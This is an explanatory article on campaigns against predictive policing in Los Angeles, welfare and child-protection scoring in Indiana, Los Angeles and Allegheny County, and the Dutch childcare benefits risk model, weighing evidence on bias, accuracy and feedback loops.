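# Campaigns against predictive policing, welfare algorithms and automated grading

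## Virginia Eubanks and the automation of American welfare

Since the 2010s, public authorities in several countries have used computer systems to help decide where police patrol, which families to investigate, who receives benefits and what grades pupils get. Campaigners have organised against some of these systems, and the arguments on both sides depend on a few technical terms.

A rule-based eligibility system applies conditions that lawmakers or officials have written down. For example, a household qualifies if its income falls below a limit and the right papers are on file. A statistical risk score ranks people, households or places by the estimated chance of an outcome such as fraud or child neglect. Analysts fit a model to past cases, and the model then raises or lowers a new case's score based on recorded facts that tended to accompany the outcome, whether or not anyone would have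 written those facts into a rule.

Modellers often have no record of what they care about, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it, such as arrests for crime. Scoring systems also produce false positives, which are people or places flagged when the predicted outcome is absent. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more real cases but also produces more false ones, and somebody has to choose the balance.

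The critics include community organisers, rights groups, litigators, journalists and academic researchers. One group of organisers, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, fought the crime-forecasting software PredPol in Los Angeles. Some critics want reform, in which the authority corrects, audits or regulates a system, while others want to abolish both the system and the practice it serves. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, extended the dispute to welfare with *Automating Inequality* (2018), a book of reporting from Indiana, Los Angeles and Pittsburgh.

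### Indiana's eligibility system

Indiana's system processed applications for food assistance (SNAP), cash assistance (TANF) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but made no predictions. In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels called the existing arrangements "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars", and that December the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise them. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) uses court records and Eubanks's reporting to reconstruct what followed. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's private call centres. People now applied online or by phone, though the state still made the final decision on eligibility.

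Previously, each caseworker had handled a fixed list of families and guided them through the forms. Under IBM, software put tasks in a queue, and callers reached a different operator each time. Clients had to send in their documents again for scanning, and many were lost. Eubanks counted about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost ones by early 2009. A single missing document could lead to a denial, which the system recorded as a failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility. The notice did not tell the client what the mistake was. Operators who had fallen behind sometimes recommended a denial just to make their processing times look better.

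One such notice went to the family of Sophie Stipes, a six-year-old whose life depended on Medicaid, after her parents made a small paperwork error. They got the coverage back in time, according to Russell-Prywata's *Book Review*, which draws on the book's account. Omega Young told a call centre that she would miss an appointment because of her cancer treatment, and lost her benefits anyway. She won her appeal on 2 March 2009, the day after she died, according to New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* (2018).

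The best-known figure from Indiana, one million applications denied in three years, appears in Macmillan's description of *Automating Inequality*. It includes people who did not qualify, and it does not show how many applications the old system would have denied. IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, before the state halted the rollout. Wu and Meyer provide a better measure by comparing enrolment in those counties with enrolment in the others, before and after automation, using records on nearly three million recipients. One year after automation, SNAP enrolment had fallen by 15%, TANF by 24% and Medicaid by 4%, relative to the counties that kept the old system. Much of the difference between programmes came from paperwork. TANF families had to prove their eligibility again every six months and Medicaid recipients usually once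 a year, so TANF families had more chances to lose their benefits.

The people who dropped off the rolls tended to be needier, with lower incomes, less schooling and more disability. Among new applicants, however, the less needy were more likely to stay out. Four years after Indiana dismantled the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower.

Daniels's administration cancelled the contract in 2009 and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, under a hybrid system of online and face-to-face service. The state and IBM then sued each other over the contract. The trial judge, David Dreyer, found largely for IBM in 2012 but blamed both sides, describing "a perfect storm of misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition", as Law360 (2012) reported. The Indiana Supreme Court reversed him on the central point in 2016 and ruled that IBM's breaches,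 taken together, were material (Justia's *State v. Int'l Bus. Machines Corp* (2016) summarises the ruling). According to Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019), IBM owed $128 million in damages, less nearly $50 million in fees that the state owed it, so it had to pay the state more than $70 million.

### Scoring homeless people in Los Angeles

Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has required the communities it funds to run "coordinated entry", which uses one standard assessment for homeless people and puts the most vulnerable first in line for housing. Los Angeles chose a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, according to the *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023), from a University of Southern California project to replace it. Each person's answers produced a score meant to reflect vulnerability. KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing* traces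 the idea to Project 50, a county programme that sought out the neediest people on Skid Row and housed them. One of those people told the station that the programme had saved his life.

Eubanks's main complaint is about the shortage of housing. Tens of thousands of people gave up intimate information to compete for far too few homes, and ranking them more precisely does not increase the supply.

Later changes to the questionnaire's use partly support her argument. Seattle and King County stopped using it to set priorities in October 2020. KCRHA's *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), a presentation by the regional homelessness authority, gives invasive questions and racial inequity as the reasons. Officials there still had to ration housing, so they ranked people first by medical risk from COVID-19 and then, from 2023, by how long they had been homeless. By June 2025 they were unhappy with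 that as well, because it relied on self-report and also lacked equity. Los Angeles County's *A Path to Equity* (2025) says coordinated entry there has had "a significant update". Loss of funding is now a larger threat to the system. LAHSA, the agency that runs it, reports that on 11 June 2026 HUD announced an immediate suspension of all its funding.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score in screening reports about children since August 2016. State law requires investigators to look into every allegation of abuse as the statute defines it. For reports of neglect or general risk, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate ("screen in") or dismiss ("screen out"). The score affects only these decisions.

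The software collects records on everyone named in the report from the county's Data Warehouse. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that this database held more than 640 million records on about a million people, from sources including child welfare, mental health and addiction services, juvenile justice, the jail and public benefits. For each child in the household, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The software turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the household's highest score.

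The score then sets the default screening decision in some cases (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the home, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the form defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or below and every child is aged seven or over, the form defaults to dismissal. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

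The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014. It predicted removal from the home and further calls to the hotline. Eubanks rightly criticized the second prediction. She told NPR that people report Black and biracial families three and a half times as often as white ones, so a model trained on calls predicts who gets reported. The county later dropped the repeat-call prediction, saying that high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. Removal is more serious than a phone call, but it is still a proxy for abuse and neglect because it records what caseworkers and a judge decided.

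### The digital poorhouse

Eubanks treats the three systems as parts of one institution. American counties once confined destitute people in poorhouses, and the "scientific charity" movement later investigated them case by case. She argues that databases and models continue to contain and punish the poor, but faster, on a larger scale and with a complexity that conceals it. She also argues that these systems hide poverty from the middle class and give the nation the "ethical distance" to make inhumane choices. Her remedy is a social movement that changes how Americans see poor people, and she considers better software a minor matter.

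Eubanks partly agrees that the harm comes from punitive policy rather than the computers that carry it out. At a New America event in 2018, she said of the oppression of the poor, "There's nothing specific about automation that does that." Indiana provides the closest thing to a test. Enrolment fell in the counties that got the new system relative to those that did not, and policy on who deserves help cannot explain the difference, because all 92 counties had the same governor and eligibility rules. But Wu and Meyer's comparison cannot isolate the effect of automation, because IBM's system also brought call centres, private staff, scanned paper and less tolerance of mistakes. Somebody also chose to count a missing document as a refusal to cooperate, when the same software could have sent a reminder.

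Indiana's new system took away the caseworker who knew the family and could fix the form. This supports a narrower version of Eubanks's thesis, that automation removes the discretion that used to soften harsh rules. The evidence for this version is strong in Indiana. It fits Los Angeles less well, because the housing shortage causes most of the harm there, and it fits Allegheny County worst, because screeners there could look up the same records by hand before 2016 and still make the final decision.

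The speakers at that event drew different conclusions about what to do. Rose Afriyie runs mRelief, a service that lets people check by text message whether they qualify for benefits, and she wanted technology that helps people get them. Mariella Saba of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition pointed to empty buildings in Los Angeles and asked who holds power over the data. Cheri Honkala, a veteran welfare rights organiser from Philadelphia, had taken more direct action in 1994, when her group broke into vacant government-owned houses and moved homeless families in.

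### Does the score penalise the use of public services?

Eubanks's most specific charge against Allegheny County is that its Data Warehouse holds data on families who rely on public therapists and drug clinics but not on those who pay for private ones. In her words, quoted by a critic of the agency in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018), the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting".

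The county published a reply on 31 January 2018. On its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which lists the reply, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that Eubanks's piece has "numerous inaccuracies". Officials denied that the tool targets poor families or that a high score automatically triggers an investigation. Eubanks (2018) answered in an open letter that February. She quoted Erin Dalton, then the county's head of data analysis, as telling her: "We definitely oversample the poor. All of the data systems we have are biased." Dalton had added that the data could still help protect children. Drawing on the county's own statement, Eubanks also wrote that receiving public services raised the score of 55% of families.

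That figure implies that for the other 45% the services made no difference or lowered the score, and it doesn't show how large the effects were. A higher score is not bias if the families really are at higher risk. The model is biased if two equally safe families get different scores because the county has data on only one of them, or if the agency removes children more readily from families it already watches and the model then learns from those removals. An outsider can check for this only with the weight the model gives to each variable. The county and its contractors refused to give Eubanks the weights in 2018. By September 2020 they were available on request, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Independent Reviews* (2020).

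In their exchange, Eubanks and the county drew different conclusions from similar figures. The county acknowledged that staff screened out 30% of the cases the tool placed at highest risk, which Eubanks took as a sign of the tool's error rate. Before the tool was introduced, screeners had dismissed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, which the county took as a sign of human error. Neither conclusion is justified without knowing what later happened to the children.

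The closest outside audit of the tool's design came in 2023, from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The audit, described in the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, found that the tool could label households with a disabled resident as higher risk than households without one. It also found that the designers could have built the model, or displayed its results, in ways that might discriminate less with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The auditors asked the county for comments and got no response. The developers' general defence is that more data improves predictions, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts with the auditors' view that the choice of data embeds values other people might contest. If the auditors are right about accuracy, the developers' defence is much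 weaker, at least for the variables the auditors tested.

### Race, accuracy and the screeners

Studies of the tool's effect on racial disparities seem to contradict each other, mostly because they compare different things. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) used more than 100,000 referrals from 2010 to 2020 to compare the gap between Black and white screen-in rates before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, as the paper discloses. The tool cut the gap by 2.0 percentage points from 10.9, or 19%. Between families with the same risk score, the gap fell by 2.7 points from 5.9, or 46%. Among investigated families, the gap in removals within three months shrank by roughly 70 to 80%. An evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and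 Lea Prince of Stanford University, which the county commissioned, also found narrower gaps, with a 32% reduction at screening.

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool labelled high-risk.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (points) |
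|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Both sets of results can be true. The tool alone would have widened the gap considerably, but screeners who consulted it became slightly more even-handed than before. Rittenhouse and colleagues fairly object that nobody designed the tool to run without people. The simulation still matters to anyone considering giving screeners less room to override the tool.

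The 46% figure is encouraging, but it has two caveats. First, it rests on the assumption that the score measures risk accurately. If the score overstates the danger in Black families, treating families with equal scores equally carries that error into decisions about whom to investigate. Second, the largest change came at the top of the scale, where screeners began to investigate more white families. A reformer may count that as progress, but someone who thinks investigations do harm will see it as harm to more families. Rittenhouse and colleagues explicitly decline to say whether anyone was better off.

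The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool was accurate for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the county sent corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and the researchers withdrew any firm conclusion. They measured accuracy by agreement with later removals, which an investigation makes more likely, so even a stable figure would be hard to interpret.

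A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, avoids part of this problem. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave screeners access to a similar tool for some referrals and withheld it for others, and fewer children went to hospital with injuries when screeners had the score. *Better Together?* (2025) also reports a smaller racial gap in investigations of low-risk children, though the estimates are imprecise. The trial is probably the best evidence that such a tool can protect children, because hospital injuries do not depend on an agency's decision to remove a child, but it tested a different model in a different county.

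All of these results depend on how screeners behave, and screeners have not simply followed the tool. In its first year, a glitch caused it to display some wrong scores. Screeners used other information they had, and their decisions followed the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the wrong ones on their screens. But some told researchers in interviews that they felt pressure to go along with the tool and had little idea how it worked. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones and rarely changed a decision to match a score. The caseworkers thought the algorithm relied too much on history and did not account for context, but the study found no principled resistance to it.

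Criticism has had more effect elsewhere. Oregon stopped using its own screening algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both after concerns about racial equity. In January 2023, Pittsburgh's public radio station reported on Justice Department scrutiny of the Allegheny tool over disability (WESA, 2023); a county spokesman replied that his agency had not heard from the department. As of October 2026, the county still describes the tool as in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county's 2024 review had described it as the likelihood that a judge would order the child's removal. Unless the model has changed since then, the page presents a prediction of removal, the model's proxy for harm, as a prediction of harm itself.

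## The Los Angeles campaign against predictive policing

In the 2010s the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) ran two forecasting programmes. Operation LASER ranked people by their police records and marked zones with a lot of gun crime, while PredPol forecast where thieves would next steal or break into cars. The department had dropped both by spring 2020. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition campaigned against both programmes. It began in 2011 as a protest against secret police files on harmless behaviour such as taking photographs in public, according to its own history, *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities*.

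### How Operation LASER chose people

The department designed LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) with a consultancy, Justice & Security Strategies, and launched it in one police area, Newton, in September 2011. By 2018 it covered 16 of the city's 21 areas. Its designers compared it to laser surgery on a tumour because officers were meant to remove violent repeat offenders without disturbing anyone else.

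The fullest account of both programmes comes from the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Analysts in each area read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after stopping someone. They picked out people with some connection to violence or guns and gave each of them points:

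- 5 for belonging to a gang
- 5 for being on parole or probation
- 5 for any previous arrest with a handgun
- 5 for any violent crime on record
- 1 for every "quality police contact" in the last two years

From 2017, a person received 5 points for each violent-crime arrest and each gun incident in the previous two years. Unlike the Allegheny score, the points did not come from a model fitted to past cases.

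The twelve people with the most points became the area's "Chronic Offenders". Officers could get a bulletin with each person's photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history, and a warning that the listing alone did not justify a stop or an arrest. The area's commander then assigned officers to follow up, for example by sending a letter, knocking on the door or checking that the person was complying with parole.

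### How PredPol chose places

The academics Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler helped found PredPol, and the LAPD first used its software in the Foothill area in 2011. The software analysed ten years of crime records, with no information about individuals, and marked boxes on a map for each 12-hour period. Officers were to visit the boxes when they had no calls to answer.

The boxes measured 500 feet by 500 feet, or about 150 metres on each side. The Inspector General's review describes a box as a "500 square foot area", but a square of that area would be about 22 feet on each side, too small to hold the police buildings that the review found inside some boxes.

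PredPol's algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula:

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λᵣ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box r at time t, and μᵣ is the box's constant background rate. The sum runs over every earlier recorded crime in the box, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the expected rate by θω at first, and the increase fades at a rate set by ω, so a car theft last night affects tonight's forecast much more than a theft last year. Over all future time, each recorded crime adds θ expected crimes.

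The algorithm uses only recorded incidents. As Ensign and colleagues point out, it therefore predicts where police will record crime, which may differ from where crime happens.

### The campaign reaches the police commission

Early in 2018 the coalition sued the department for records on its predictive programmes. That May the coalition published a report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which drew on residents' testimony and newly released police documents. The Intercept (2018) quoted the report's central charge, that the programmes created a "racist feedback loop". In such a loop, a programme sends more police to a neighbourhood, they find more crime there, and the programme then uses their records to send more patrols. The coalition's survey of residents suggested that a small group experienced most of the police stops, although people who answer a campaign group's survey may not be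 typical.

The coalition also took its complaints to the inspector general, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. On 24 July 2018 the police commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, held a special meeting at which the coalition, the ACLU of Southern California and police commanders spoke. Three weeks later the commission ordered a review, and the department suspended its Chronic Offender Program the same month. The suspension is the clearest sign of the campaign's influence, because it came before the review had produced any findings.

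### The Inspector General's review

The review, published in March 2019, found that LASER often failed to single out the most violent people in each area, as it was supposed to. The database held 637 people, including former targets, and 112 of them had no points. Of the 255 people whose points were broken down by category, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime, though some may have had older arrests because the 2017 rules counted only the last two years. Investigators visited eight areas and found that two ignored the points system, five took informal suggestions from officers and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime.

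Other findings favour the department. Of the people then active on the list, 53% were Latino, 31% Black and 15% white. The corresponding shares of the LAPD's arrests for violent crime between 2012 and 2018 were 49%, 34% and 12%, so LASER added no obvious racial skew to the one already in the arrests. Critics can rightly answer that arrests are only a proxy for violence and reflect any bias in policing, but that bias is probably smaller for robbery and homicide than for drug possession, where police have more choice about whom to search.

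The records show little police contact with many of the people on the lists, which the coalition calls "secret hit lists". Nearly 30% had no entries describing police activity. When officers looked for someone, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. Investigators could tie only one complaint and one less serious use of force to the programme. However, for about half of the recorded activity, including most of the arrests, they could not tell whether LASER had prompted it, so the programme's effect may have been larger.

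There was little evidence that LASER reduced crime. The consultancy that designed it credited it with a fall in homicides in Newton from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but that is one area over one year, and the consultancy was evaluating its own programme. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the LASER zones and by 4% outside them. About half the police hours logged in the zones came from empty parked cars, partly because three zones contained police buildings.

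PredPol's records were no better. For one area, Devonshire, one tracking system showed that officers spent 3,877 hours in the boxes in 2018, while another showed 901. In January 2019 police made 24,247 visits to boxes across the city, and 74% of them lasted less than a minute. Many were probably cars driving past. This complicates both sides' arguments, because such short visits are unlikely to produce many biased stops or prevent much crime.

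The department ended LASER in April 2019 and stopped using PredPol in April 2020. Chief Michel Moore attributed the second decision to the pandemic's effect on the budget, while the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credits its own organising. The budget explanation is slightly odd, because the company was supplying the software free at the time of the review, though a future contract could have cost money. The budget and the campaign probably both mattered, because the department needed savings and could not demonstrate the programme's benefits, and campaigners had made the programme difficult to defend.

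### Testing the feedback-loop argument

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac made the best-known argument that predictive policing can create a feedback loop, using a simulation of drug policing in Oakland. They used public health data to estimate where drug users lived and ran PredPol's algorithm on the city's drug-crime records. When they added the crimes that simulated patrols discovered to those records, the forecasts moved far away from the estimated pattern of drug use. The algorithm kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, which tended to be poor and to have large minority populations.

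Ensign and colleagues explained why this happens with a model of one officer and two areas, A and B. In the model, an urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours is the estimate of where crime happens.

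If the two areas have the same crime rate, the mix still settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%, B gets all the patrols in the long run. This happens because the officer finds slightly more crime per visit in B, each discovery makes another visit to B more likely, and A produces no records when no officer is there.

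Reports from victims weaken this loop because they come in no matter where the officer is. They do not remove it, and their effect depends on how much of the data they supply. In the example, B has 52.4% of the crime. If victims' reports and police discoveries carry equal weight, the formula in *Runaway Feedback Loops* gives B 53.6% of the patrols. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, B gets about 62%, which is well above its share of the crime but less than the 100% it would get without reports.

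The LAPD used PredPol for car theft and theft from cars, which owners usually report and patrols seldom discover. The simulated patrols in Oakland were looking for drug crime, which seldom has a victim who calls the police. The simulation's runaway feedback loop therefore does not apply to Los Angeles's use of the software, although a weaker loop is still likely.

Victims' reports are also biased. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, discuss an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts with low reporting got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had. In that case, the error leaves victims with too little police attention.

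LASER's design had a more direct feedback loop. The department encouraged officers to seek out people on the list and suggested stopping and interviewing them. If the interview card mentioned a gun, the person could get another point. Most people with detailed scores had fewer than five of these points, so gang membership and arrests usually counted for more. Even so, the department later proposed to stop using police contacts or gang membership to select people.

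### What the trials and simulations found

PredPol's founders tested the algorithm in randomised trials in three areas of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent, in England. Officers patrolled boxes chosen by the algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. According to the Office of the Inspector General, crime was almost twice as likely in the algorithm's boxes. Patrols there reduced expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from patrolling the analysts' boxes. A second paper, on the Los Angeles data, found no statistically significant change in the minority share of arrests. Police made more arrests in the algorithm's boxes, but those places also had more crime.

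The trials are better evidence on crime than anything in the LAPD's own records, even though the founders had a financial interest in the result. They are weaker evidence on bias, because they only compared the algorithm's choice of hot spots with the analysts'. If the analysts were already sending too many officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods and the algorithm did the same, the trials would show no difference. Semsar and colleagues add that the arrest study did not examine where police would concentrate after long use of the software, which is when a feedback loop would appear.

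Their own simulation compares PredPol's algorithm over 300 days in Baltimore with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping, which sends police to places with a lot of past crime. They ran eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether victims' reports counted. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. However, its patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight, so its advantage might not last.

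The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the simulation used. With only aggravated assaults, PredPol moved police towards Black neighbourhoods over time, but with all crimes it moved them towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. The simulation treats police records as a complete list of crimes and assumes that patrols deter nobody, so it is a poor guide to what would happen in Baltimore. But hot-spot mapping also had feedback loops in the simulation, so police would not necessarily become fairer by giving up the software.

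### PredPol's targets, accuracy and closure

In 2021 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, worked with Gizmodo to analyse 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 jurisdictions. Neighbourhoods with the most forecasts tended to have more Black, Latino and low-income residents. This pattern could reflect bias or real differences in crime or reporting, but it shows that an algorithm can produce racially uneven forecasts without using data on race.

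The Markup returned to the subject in 2023 and checked 23,631 forecasts from 2018 for places in Plainfield, New Jersey, that police had not patrolled. Fewer than 100, under half a percent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. Each forecast covered one small box for one shift, so even a useful forecast would usually be wrong. The trials' finding that the algorithm did almost twice as well as human analysts could still be correct, even if both missed nearly all the time. A police force deciding whether to buy the software would need to know both how often its forecasts are right and how they compare with those of analysts.

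PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, hired Geolitica's engineers.

### Abolitionists against reformers

The coalition has also attacked other critics of predictive policing. In a December 2016 letter, *Predictive Policing*, it criticized a report on the technology by Upturn, a Washington advocacy group, for lacking a thorough investigation. According to Community Resource Hub's page on the coalition's own 2018 report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, the coalition regarded policing as "inherently violent and flawed by design" and so did not ask for "transparency" or "oversight". The coalition also accused academics of deep complicity. It worries that researchers who document a system's flaws help the police build a better one.

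Events in Los Angeles give this argument some support. After the criticism of LASER, the department planned a revised programme with narrower selection, a right of appeal and central oversight. It announced another programme, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, in the same month that it stopped using PredPol. In a letter that July, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020) objected that the new programme also relied on the department's "vast Architecture of Surveillance".

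Ensign and colleagues propose a correction to PredPol's input data that would let it learn the true crime rates. A reformer would see this as removing a serious fault, while the coalition would see it as making the patrols it opposes more efficient. Better accuracy cannot settle this disagreement, because the coalition objects to the power of the police, however accurately they direct it. The coalition goes much further than the European Union, which has banned some person-based crime prediction but not the policing around it.

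Reformers reasonably reply that people in high-crime neighbourhoods need protection too, and that officers without software still have to decide where to go. The coalition distrusts official oversight but has also benefited from it, since some of the most damaging facts about LASER came from an official review.

### The Flock suspension

In 2026 the same disagreement arose over licence-plate readers, which identify cars rather than forecast crime. Flock Safety operated 138 of these cameras in Los Angeles. In May the coalition sued for records of the police department's dealings with the company and obtained the 2023 agreement between the two, according to *LAPD Suspends Contract with Flock Safety For Now*, a sympathetic Knock LA article by a writer who is also an organiser.

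*LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) reported that the LAPD's agreement with Flock Safety expired on 11 July and the department did not renew it. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* (2026), confirmed that the agreement had lapsed but dates the expiry to June. The department's chief information officer cited "serious concerns around civil liberties and civil rights issues". Campaigners' main fear was that immigration agents would get the data. Knock LA cites a CalMatters finding that police departments in Southern California, including the LAPD, had shared such data with federal immigration agencies more than 100 times. The LAPD says that nobody used its Flock data to assist Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

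On 14 July the police commission approved the inspector general's recommendations not to install new plate readers or sign new contracts for them until the city had consulted the public. An audit of two months in 2025 had found that the readers helped police recover 337 stolen vehicles and make 74 arrests. In a two-month period, police also investigated 161 people whose cars were not stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. These were also false positives, but they came from errors in the department's system rather than a forecast.

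The department still wanted a new contract. Los Angeles Council District 13 told residents in *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026) that the police had not left Flock and were negotiating with it. Under the proposed terms, the department would own all the data, and Flock could not share it or use it to train AI. The police also wanted civil penalties if Flock passed data to agencies that did not comply with state and local law, according to Fox LA's *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements* (2026).

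A reformer could see those terms as a substantial gain. Grace Zhang, an organiser with the coalition, called the plan "damage control" and said, "Our demand has never been a kinder, gentler surveillance state." The department still had agreements for licence-plate data with two other companies, Axon and Motorola.

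## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, did far more documented harm than either of the Los Angeles programmes. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their childcare benefit, and in January 2021 the cabinet resigned over it. Official records suggest that a harsh repayment rule did more of the damage than the algorithm often blamed for the scandal, a risk score the tax authority used that discriminated against foreigners.

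### How a small error became a large debt

The Dutch state subsidises childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, according to Amnesty International's report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The benefits office, Toeslagen, which was part of the tax authority at the time of the scandal, pays the money in advance. After the end of the year, it works out the final amount and reclaims any excess.

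Parents must pay the rest of the cost themselves. Until late 2019, the office treated the benefit as all or nothing. If a parent paid their share late or incompletely, or a signature was missing from the childcare contract, the office could reclaim the whole benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law several times, according to a case summary from the University of Antwerp.

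Suppose a single mother's childcare cost €18,000 a year and the state covered 96% of it. She received €17,280 in advance and owed the nursery the remaining €720, but she paid only €500. Under a proportionate rule, her benefit would have been 96% of the €17,780 the nursery received, and she would have repaid about €211. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €17,280, or €34,560 if officials found the same shortfall in two years. According to the University of Antwerp, the average demand was between €27,500 and €30,000.

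Poorer families tended to owe more because they had received more. If the office had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and then refused to let them pay in instalments. Some families lost their homes.

### The risk classification model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran a risk classification model every month, just before paying out childcare and rent benefits. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones for the risk of error. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reconstructed how it worked from the office's records and staff statements. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications how many points to give each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. The points produced a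 score between 0 and 1, and the applications with the highest scores went to an official, who could not see which indicators had raised the score.

The regulator reported that officials reviewed the top 100 applications each month, but that cannot be right for the whole period. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a 2022 finance ministry analysis, counted about 26,000 reviews of childcare applications between 2014 and 2019, or more than 350 a month.

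A high score led to a review by an official, not to an automatic cut. New applicants got no money until the review was over, while parents who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount. The official checked the file and often wrote to ask for proof. As in Indiana, a family could then lose its benefit over a missing document. The law required the office to send a reminder first, but *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of these reviews, found that the office seldom did. The study sampled 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and officials had then stopped. In 88 of them, the parent had answered a request for documents incompletely or not at all, and the office had sent only six of these parents a reminder. Officials cut or stopped 60 to 70% of all applications the model selected.

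### Nationality as an indicator

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, Dutch citizens received 8 points and non-citizens −1. More points presumably meant lower risk, since the director of the benefits office said that being foreign raised the risk. The indicator could not produce a high risk score by itself. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, so the model did not penalise them for their second nationality, although the office used second nationalities in other fraud investigations.

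The office removed the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions, but foreigners continued to get high scores. The ministry analysed one month in 2019 and found that 21% of the 1,000 childcare applicants with the highest risk scores lacked Dutch nationality, compared with under 5% of the rest. Other indicators acted as proxies. One measured how long ago a person's citizen service number became active and, according to the office's own documentation, was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median was two years among the people selected for review and 28 years among all recipients.

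The selected parents were also much poorer, with an average income of about €15,000, compared with €38,000 for all recipients, and only 23% had a partner, compared with 86%. The ministry pointed out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. This reasonably explains some of the difference in income, but it does not justify an indicator meant to find recent immigrants.

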